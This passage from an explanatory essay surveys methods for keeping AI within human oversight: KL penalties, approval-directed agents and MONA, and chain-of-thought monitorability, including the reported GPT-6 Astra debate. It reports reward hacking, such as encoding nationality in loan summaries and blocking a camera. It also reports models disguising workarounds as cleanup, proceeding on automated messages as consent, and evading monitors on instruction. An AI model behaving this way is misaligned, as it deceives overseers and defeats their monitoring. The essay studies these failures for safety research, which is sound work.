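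### Paying for each departure

Developers of language models have more often used a penalty. They start with a base policy π₀, usually a model that imitates human writing, and use reinforcement learning to find a new policy π that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from π₀. It is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs x that the new policy produces, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows when the new policy often does things that were rare under the old one. β sets the penalty per nat.

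The best policy under this rule has a simple form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward for x and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the result for β = 1 and interprets it as an update of beliefs, with the base policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

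A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for diverging from the base policy. If an event has probability p under the base policy, the way to make it certain with the least divergence is to drop every output outside the event and scale up the rest proportionally. Each remaining output is then 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/p), or about 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event.

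The penalty applies only once, but the machine may receive the reward many times. Over a task of 10,000 steps, 13.8 nats averages little more than a thousandth of a nat per step. If β is 1 and the unlikely behaviour adds 0.01 to the reward at every step, the machine gains 100 in total reward for a penalty of 13.8.

The penalty is also a weaker safeguard than quantilizing for the same divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, from its base policy, and it keeps the probability of our one-in-a-million disaster below one in 10,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that probability to about 38 per cent. This is because KL divergence is an average over actions, whereas a quantilizer caps the increase in each action's probability.

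Farquhar and colleagues object that the divergence isn't directly connected to danger. A harmless change of spelling throughout a long document can use up more nats than one sentence that gives away a password. They also point out that developers can't easily judge how strong to make the penalty if they can't detect the bad behaviour it is meant to prevent.

### When the base policy only resembles a person

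A major advantage of the KL penalty is that it is infinite for any action that has zero probability under the base policy. If the base policy were a perfect model of a trustworthy person, the machine would never do anything that person would certainly never do. But developers have only an imperfect imitator, which can rarely rule out the possibility that a person would take a given action.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine kept close to a good imitator of a person can still be far from the person. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but the imitator presses it once in 1,000 times. A machine that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

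Their main theorem is about an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could predict the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each program has a twin that makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, then predicts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Until then, the evidence fits both equally well, so the imitator can't rule the twin out. The weight it gives the twin depends on how much longer the twin is than the original.

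If the twin were only 20 bits longer than the original, its weight would be about a millionth as large, and a machine could switch to the twin's behaviour using about 13.9 nats. A real twin would probably need many more bits. With 1,000 extra bits, the switch would take about 693 nats, which is a lot for one conversation but not for a machine that runs for years.

The penalty doesn't depend on how well the person behaves, and collecting more records hardly raises it. More records only make it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous amounts of training data.

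Nobody can build the idealised imitator, so the researchers looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student. A second, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats, instead of a penalty, for a whole conversation of up to 256 tokens.

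With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral (0.5). The teacher used most of the budget in the first few turns, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used nearly the whole budget trying to.

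Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would have a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the trained teacher probably differed from real people by more than the 10 nats it was allowed to differ from the model of them. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 10-nat teacher's about 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's about 89 per cent.

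The experiment shows a chain of fairly plausible steps leading to a conversation that few people would have, though a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, in particular the claim that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple. In longer conversations, silence was just as common for the 10-nat teacher and more common for the 20-nat one, even though the budget per word was smaller. Developers should therefore worry about the total divergence over a task, even when the average per word is small.

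### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the base policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three models give one action probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and give the only alternative 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The imitator assigns 0 to the first action and 0.6 to the alternative. With the remaining probability of 0.4, it asks a person what to do.

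As long as the set of models includes the correct one, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Penalizing a machine for departing from the imitator is then at least as strict as penalizing it for departing from the person. The rule becomes, roughly, "don't do anything I *might* never do". The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero over time, but somebody has to be available in the meantime. A machine that waits for help may also be useless in an emergency.

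Researchers don't yet know how to build this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same thing. The imitator would also copy the person's bad habits.

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every leading language model used the KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some more recent projects leave it out. Other researchers have tried being cautious when estimating the reward instead of when predicting what a person would do. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the model that predicts human ratings to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, and reports that language models then did better without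 the KL penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar caution to choosing the best of several answers, with proofs for deliberately simplified cases. Neither paper tests the imitator that asks for help, and a cautious reward model does not guarantee that the machine stays close to anything a person would do.

### Approval before the outcome

A machine can also choose actions that people would approve of. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the machine predicts how highly its human operator would rate each available action "upon reflection", then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

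The operator of an approval-directed machine rates its actions rather than their results. In chess, a goal-directed machine plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed one plays the move its operator would consider best. The approval-directed machine therefore plays only about as well as the weaker of machine and operator, since it can't find moves beyond its own ability and won't play moves its operator would reject. Christiano hoped to raise this limit gradually by giving operators better assistance as machines improved.

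Mistakes tend to be milder when a machine does what its operator would approve of than when it pursues a goal. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, because correction would interfere with that goal. If an operator rates actions carelessly, an approval-directed machine will probably do careless work, which people can notice and fix.

Operators still have to choose their ratings sensibly. Suppose a machine must decide whether to drive over a bridge. It believes that the bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that the operator knows whether it will. If the operator rates the best option 1 and every other option 0, driving over has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the machine drives over. The operator would do better to rate an unnecessary detour 0.995, since it adds only a few minutes. The detour's expected rating rises to just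 over 0.995, and the machine avoids the bridge.

### How MONA trains a machine

Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), for training neural networks. They address reward hacking, in which a machine earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. They focus on hacks that need several steps, none of which would earn the reward alone.

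Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to high reward later, whether or not anybody understands why. MONA prevents later rewards from influencing earlier actions. Training works as follows:

1. The machine takes one step, such as writing a message or running a command.
2. An overseer scores the immediate result, r^I.
3. The overseer also predicts how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and turns the prediction into a second score, r^A. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens.
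4. The training algorithm makes the step more likely if r^I + r^A is high. Rewards from later steps don't count towards it.

The machine is trained to look only one step ahead, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's predictions. Suppose a company trains an agent to make money online, and the agent discovers that it can send ransomware, but a scanner blocks the malicious code. Ordinary reinforcement learning may then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because this leads to more money later. Under MONA, the agent gets no reward for compressing the code unless the overseer thinks it is a useful step. This is true even if the overseer doesn't know that compression can hide the code.

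Limiting machines to what people would do or approve protects people from some plans they can't recognise as bad, which neither a scanner nor a careful inspector can do. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the aim is to get agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict.

The method can let a machine do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer accurately predicts the reward that a human expert would go on to earn after each step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent would then earn at least as much as the expert on average. At every step, the agent picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position, rather than copying the expert's own choice.

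### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the first two, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash performed two-step tasks.

| Environment | The task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests for a program, then write the program | Easy tests, and code that does badly on independent tests | Lower training reward, but better code on the independent tests |
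| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hides the nationality in the wording | Decisions that do not depend on nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

The most striking result came from the loan experiment. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning came to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality, and could then use that tone to make the decision. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it praised a "very low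 debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little money to spare.

*MONA three month later*, a later update, reports that this hidden signalling also appeared when the researchers removed the monitor. The monitor was evidently not the cause, so removing such monitors would not solve the problem. The researchers suspect the model's earlier safety training had already taught it not to mention nationality.

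Both methods used the same rewards in the two language-model environments, so the improvement came from how training used those rewards. But the environments are artificial. The researchers told the programming model to behave like a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement. In the main camera experiment, they calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. When they added errors to that approval, a purely one-step agent became less reliable, but an agent that looked a few steps ahead could still do the task without cheating if the errors were moderate.

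Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the published data from a neural-network version of the camera experiment, but did not run a new full-scale test. In those data, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to tell honest actions from cheating. His best agent under this overseer never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer.

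That zero is not very reassuring, since an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage the more complicated cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might produce more honest work, more cheating or both. Heath blames too little training and calls the runs pilots.

### Approval that depends on results

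MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on what happens afterward. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with the loan agent. They had a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used its success as the approval for the first step. The agent soon learned again to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, because the fixed model responded to the tone.

Consulting better forecasters can bring back the same problem. An overseer might set up a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well each step will turn out. A trader who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward and bet on it without telling anyone why, and the overseer would then approve the step. The safest approach is for overseers to approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues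 usually prefer to ask how useful a step will be if the machine continues the task, since judging a plan is easier than producing one.

Judging every step could also take a lot of computation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback* imagined training an agent to use a computer, with three language models debating each action in 10,000 tokens. If each action took the agent about ten tokens, the debate would be about 1,000 times as long as the action.

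### Where advance approval fails

An overseer who approves of bad actions will get a machine that takes them. A bigoted loan officer, for example, could train a MONA agent to discriminate openly. The agent still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is, so MONA does nothing to stop persuasive answers from misleading people.

It also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming environment, an agent could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for overseers to judge accurately, and certainly too small for one step to do serious harm, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable machine.

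Several approved steps can still add up to something harmful. MONA removes the reward for planning such a sequence, but the machine might stumble on one, or might already have had a tendency towards it before MONA training. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one found through optimisation during training. This seems right for elaborate schemes such as the trading program's secret message, which are very unlikely to happen by chance. Their argument is less reassuring for simple harms, such as a hundred sensible cost cuts that together leave a hospital without spare beds.

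The main drawback of this approach is that it loses good steps that look bad to the overseer. Experts at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They allow the agent to explain a step before the overseer rates it. This might stop the overseer from rejecting some good moves, but it would also reward the agent for making a bad move sound good.

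## Keeping a machine's reasoning readable

An overseer who has to approve a machine's next step can judge it better after reading the reasoning behind it. Many language models make this possible by writing out a chain of thought before they act or answer. They do this because it helps them solve hard problems, not because anyone introduced it as a safety measure, so these texts may shrink or disappear if engineers find a more efficient way to get the same results.

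### Why language models write things down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads and writes text in tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each change the numbers. At the top layer, the network uses the vector to choose the next token. It then adds that token to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

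A leading model has around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each layer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but one pass through all the layers allows only about 100 steps that depend on each other. A problem that takes 250 such steps can't be solved in one pass, but the model can work out the first part, write down an intermediate result, and start the next pass with that result in its input. If a model with L layers writes T tokens of working before the first token of its answer, it can carry out up to L × (T + 1) steps in a row. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 100,000 steps instead of 100.

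In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why a model has to do some of its reasoning in text. While the network processes a token, it can look up vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but information can only move from lower layers to higher ones. Writing a token is the only way to bring a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

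In the early 2020s researchers found that language models do better when prompted to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length, using reinforcement learning that usually scores only the final answer. An unscored chain of thought can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as a plan to cheat.

### A useful accident

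Korbak and colleagues, a group of about forty that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want developers to use this readability while it lasts. A second AI system can read each chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, and the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one or have someone review it. Models that exploit a flaw in their scoring or follow malicious instructions on a website often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". Reading the text can also show that a test is faulty, for instance because the model has inferred that it is being tested.

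How much people can rely on such monitoring depends on why the model wrote its reasoning down. If the task is too hard to do without written reasoning, that reasoning has to appear somewhere in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect that the most serious harms, such as long, well-hidden sabotage, will usually take enough planning to require it. If the task is easier, the model may write its reasoning down without needing to, and that tendency can change. For such tasks, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

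Even on hard tasks, the argument shows only that the text contains some of the reasoning, not that people can understand it. A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings. Current models mostly don't, because they learned to write from human text and tend to use language as people do. The worrying part of the reasoning might also be short enough for the model to leave out of the text, while the rest looks harmless. Some dangerous actions need hardly any reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important jobs.

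Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could make the text less useful:

- More reinforcement learning might let the text drift away from readable English, because the score depends on whether the answer is right, and not on whether anybody can follow the working.
- Developers might score the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or remove offensive remarks. The model could then learn to write acceptable reasoning that has less to do with its decision.
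- Training on the final answer might change the chain of thought indirectly, since the same weights produce both.
- New designs might let a model do long reasoning without writing anything.

The second of these can happen by accident. OpenAI has admitted that it unintentionally scored chains of thought while training some of its models, although its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability.

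The group recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release it. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. The group doesn't want an absolute rule, because supervising the reasoning directly might make models much better behaved while making them only slightly harder to monitor.

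### A text can be incomplete and still give the machine away

Researchers used to ask mainly whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. People also give reasons that were not the real causes of their choices.

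Monitorability is less demanding, because it only requires that a reader can work out some particular fact about the model's behaviour. A chain of thought that skips most of the arithmetic is a poor record of the computation, but it can still warn a reader if it mentions that the model is about to delete the failing tests. Conversely, a complete and accurate record in jargon nobody knows would be faithful but useless to a monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easy measurements, legibility and coverage. Roughly, a text is legible if a person can follow it, and has good coverage if it includes the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

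OpenAI measures monitorability more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it published with that model, describes tests in which the model performs a task and a second model answers a question about what it did. The tests come in three kinds:

- The testers change something, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether this influenced the answer.
- The task has only a few possible solutions, such as a theorem with one known line of proof, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
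- The testers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, whereas one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none. In these tests, monitors did considerably better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions, and longer chains generally helped. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper behind the tests, reports that monitoring also improves if somebody asks the model follow-up questions and gives the monitor the model's reasoning behind its replies.

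A model's chain of thought can reveal what its actions alone do not. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81 per cent), but sometimes (27 per cent) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Someone who saw only its actions might have concluded that it mistook these messages for a person's consent. In some cases, however, its chain of thought had correctly identified them as automated.

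### Reasoning in vectors

Writing is a slow way for a network to pass on a result. After about 100 layers, the network has produced a vector of thousands of numbers, which it has to reduce to a single token. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, choosing one conveys at most about 18 bits. A vector of 8,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 128,000 bits, about 7,000 times as much. Most of that capacity probably holds nothing useful for the next step, but reducing the vector to a token may still lose a lot.

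"Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that stays in vectors. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The network processes its input through all its layers, as usual.
2. It sends the final vector back to an early layer instead of turning it into a token.
3. It processes the vector again, and repeats this as often as the problem requires.
4. It writes the answer only when it has finished.

Feeding a result back in this way makes the network recurrent. A person who inspected it between the second and third steps would find only a row of numbers, such as 0.4, 0.1, 5 and 0.443, which nobody can yet reliably translate into words.

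Recurrence can also be limited. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer network that loops through its second and third layers three times before moving on to the fourth. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network has a depth of eight with only four layers' worth of weights. It then writes a token, as any other transformer would. Engineers call this a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. It is commercially attractive because it can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

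The gain from looping is limited because a repeated layer applies the same knowledge again, whereas an extra layer with its own weights can store more. Astral Codex Ten compares looping to giving a mathematician more time instead of finding a better one. Looping also uses computing power, and if the total is fixed, a model that uses twice as much on each token can write only half as many. At some point it does better to stop looping and write something down. Developers also don't yet know how to train a model to reason through an arbitrary number of loops. Models learned from human writing how people work through problems in words, but there is no comparable collection of human thoughts recorded as vectors.

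### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but would leave less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026) writes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development and identified the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

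Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He also wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues fourteen months earlier.

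Astral Codex Ten explains the argument behind Pachocki's figure. Suppose working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A network with a depth of 100 has to write something down about ten times, and a monitor may notice. A network that reaches a depth of 1,000 by looping might write nothing, but so might one with 1,000 ordinary layers. The danger comes from the total depth, whether loops or ordinary layers provide it. Developers have been adding layers for years without an outcry (GPT-2 had 48 and GPT-3 had 96), and a loop that only doubles the depth continues this trend.

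Hashim reports that some critics object to any step that trades monitorability for performance, however small the loop, because companies will find it harder to refuse the next one. A loop is also easy to extend. A company that has learned to train a model with three rounds of the loop can try six, while doubling the number of real layers would make the model much bigger.

Pachocki is right about depth, but depth turned out to be a poor guide to how much Astra could do without writing. In OpenAI's own tests, published two days after the press report, Astra could do far more than earlier models when prevented from reasoning in text. The system card refers to results from the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Its depth can't have grown nearly that much if it is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so each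 layer was evidently doing more useful work.

### What OpenAI measured

According to the system card, Astra's chain of thought is considerably harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it, is mostly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length, much of the gap disappeared for longer ones.

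Some of it remained. In a test on health questions called Patient Opinion, information that the testers added changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like independent reasons for them. Astra's final answers acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did, so here the answers were more informative than the reasoning. In impossible coding tasks, Sol described its workaround fairly openly as a way around the rules, while Astra often presented the same kind of trick as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

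OpenAI also measured how well each model can control its chain of thought on request. Testers might tell the model to avoid a certain word in its reasoning, or to alternate between capital and small letters, while it solves a problem. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent.

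Only six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had presented low scores on the same measure as good news. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled 0.3 per cent of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, and most of the models in the accompanying study stayed below 10 per cent. Longer chains are harder to control, so the 0.3 per cent can't be compared directly with Astra's score. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, flagged the mistake, and then used it four more times.

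The study also found that reinforcement learning reduced this ability by more than a factor of ten, but Astra's ability grew during reinforcement learning. A finding that seemed to hold across many models stopped holding within half a year, which is a good reason to measure each new model.

Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers instructed it to, but OpenAI's results suggest that it could do so only on tasks it can complete without written reasoning. This fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues that models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks. This protection may weaken as models improve, because fewer tasks are hard for them.

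OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests indicated that the model behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, observes that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. These trends are connected, because some of the evidence for better behaviour comes from monitors. OpenAI's monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, so shorter reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the fall in flags. But Pachocki warned at a briefing that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

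The company said it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain why Astra controlled its chain of thought so much better, and fairly confident that significant direct scoring of the text did not explain it either. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, questions this account. It accepts that greater ability explains a large part of the decline in monitorability, but argues that the decline is too big for that to be the only cause. It also notes that training data may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought. If OpenAI is right that capability is the cause, the post argues, that is even more worrying, because the next model will be more capable still.

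### Four causes and a price

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a fuller investigation published in November, examines how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Both are easier to measure than monitorability itself. The models range from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to a summary by the business magazine Inc. Russia.

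| Factor | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes also let models do more without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | It can make models better at controlling their chain of thought |
| Training on text that other models wrote | It can do the same |

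The second row is consistent with what OpenAI said in September. The company ruled out architecture as the reason for Astra's greater control over its text, but it didn't rule out that architecture had reduced Astra's need to write. This distinction does little to help oversight, because a monitor has nothing to read when a model writes nothing, whether or not the model could have controlled the text.

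The first row is the hardest to do anything about. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. The purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity reliably do more without a chain of thought. A plausible reason is that people often write an answer straight after the question, without the working, and a model predicts that answer better if it can do the working silently.

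OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The decline in monitorability may be smaller than its two measurements suggest, because OpenAI calls them imperfect stand-ins and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests the models with more control over their text were no better at evading a monitor. But later that month thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's assessment that the next version of Astra was harder still to monitor in some tests.

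Developers can gain some readability by using more computing power. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

A hypothetical example shows how the tax arises. A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce each token. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a model with 25 billion weights needs 8,000. The large model uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the small one 4 × 10¹⁴, so the readable solution takes twice as much computation. It also takes longer, because the model generates tokens one at a time. A company that answers millions of questions a day would notice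 the difference, but a hospital or a power company might gladly accept it for a few important decisions.

Unlike the loss of performance that Michie and Johnston accepted, this tax may leave the answer just as good and only make it more expensive to produce. But the exchange doesn't work for the most capable model, because there is no larger model for it to match. To get more writing from it, its developers have to make it write text it doesn't need, and unnecessary text is easier to leave incomplete.

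Extra training may help with that. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing chains of thought that are informative about its output. The method measures this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model complies with half of all risky requests and refuses the rest. An observer who hasn't read the reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will comply. If the reasoning lets the observer predict the outcome with 90 per cent confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information.

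The method doesn't score the model on a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a monitor. In three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, the method made it easier to monitor each time. That is encouraging, but a model whose text was deliberately damaged in training may be easier to repair than one that no longer relies on the text. A chain of thought can also be a good predictor of what the model will do without showing why.

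### Looking inside the network

If the text eventually stops being enough, people could try to read the vectors and weights directly. OpenAI is investigating monitors that work on a model's internal activity. The Astra system card says the company will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model will stay aligned in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't say where the limit is. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before people could rely on it to oversee AI agents.

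Ordinary networks are hard to read partly because nearly every unit connects to many others and takes part in many unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models with nearly all the weights fixed at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. They then gave the models simple tasks and removed every part that a task didn't need, leaving a circuit, a small piece of the network that does the task on its own.

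One task was to finish a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later layer uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text. A person can check this account by deleting connections and seeing whether the model fails as expected.

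Gao and colleagues also found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those of ordinary models that predict text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the models less capable. Making the whole network bigger allowed a model to be both more capable and easier to read. However, the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the leading models have many thousands of times more.

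Sparse networks need so much computing power that nobody will run a general-purpose assistant on one. They might be practical for a small component that makes one critical decision, such as whether to open a valve. Gao and colleagues also tried linking sparse models to ordinary ones, so that the readable network would help explain the unreadable one, but the results were preliminary. If this works, people would train the sparse network once for research and keep using the ordinary one.

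Better interpretability tools could let more machines meet a standard of human understanding without lowering the standard. A rule that a radiologist must be able to follow how a classifier reached its warning excludes far fewer classifiers if the radiologist has a good tool for looking inside them. Microscopes similarly let biologists study bacteria too small to see with the naked eye. An engineer who accepts this comparison will fund such tools before agreeing to restrict the machines.

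But being able to read each part of a system doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the whole, as the decision trees for chess endings showed. A person can follow a circuit that matches quotation marks, but a decision to recommend surgery might involve millions of connections, and knowing what each one does would not help someone who has to decide within hours. Another AI system would almost certainly have to summarise them, using concepts that the reader knows. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could learn some new concepts, but they had time to study and a board on which to test them.

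Tools that read a network's internals can be wrong, just as a chain of thought can. Researchers could test them as OpenAI tests its monitors, by giving a model a known reason to misbehave and checking whether the tool detects it. If tools passed such tests on models that write out little or none of their reasoning, developers would have a good reason to give up readable reasoning. Until then, a developer who gives it up for better performance loses a working safeguard before a replacement exists.

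## Is a good record enough to trust a machine no one understands?

People who can read neither a machine's chain of thought nor its internal computations can still look at how well it has done so far. The case for human limits depends on this record not being enough, because its third premise is that people can tell good decisions from bad only if the machine stays within what they understand. Medicine seems to be full of counterexamples to that premise.

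### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

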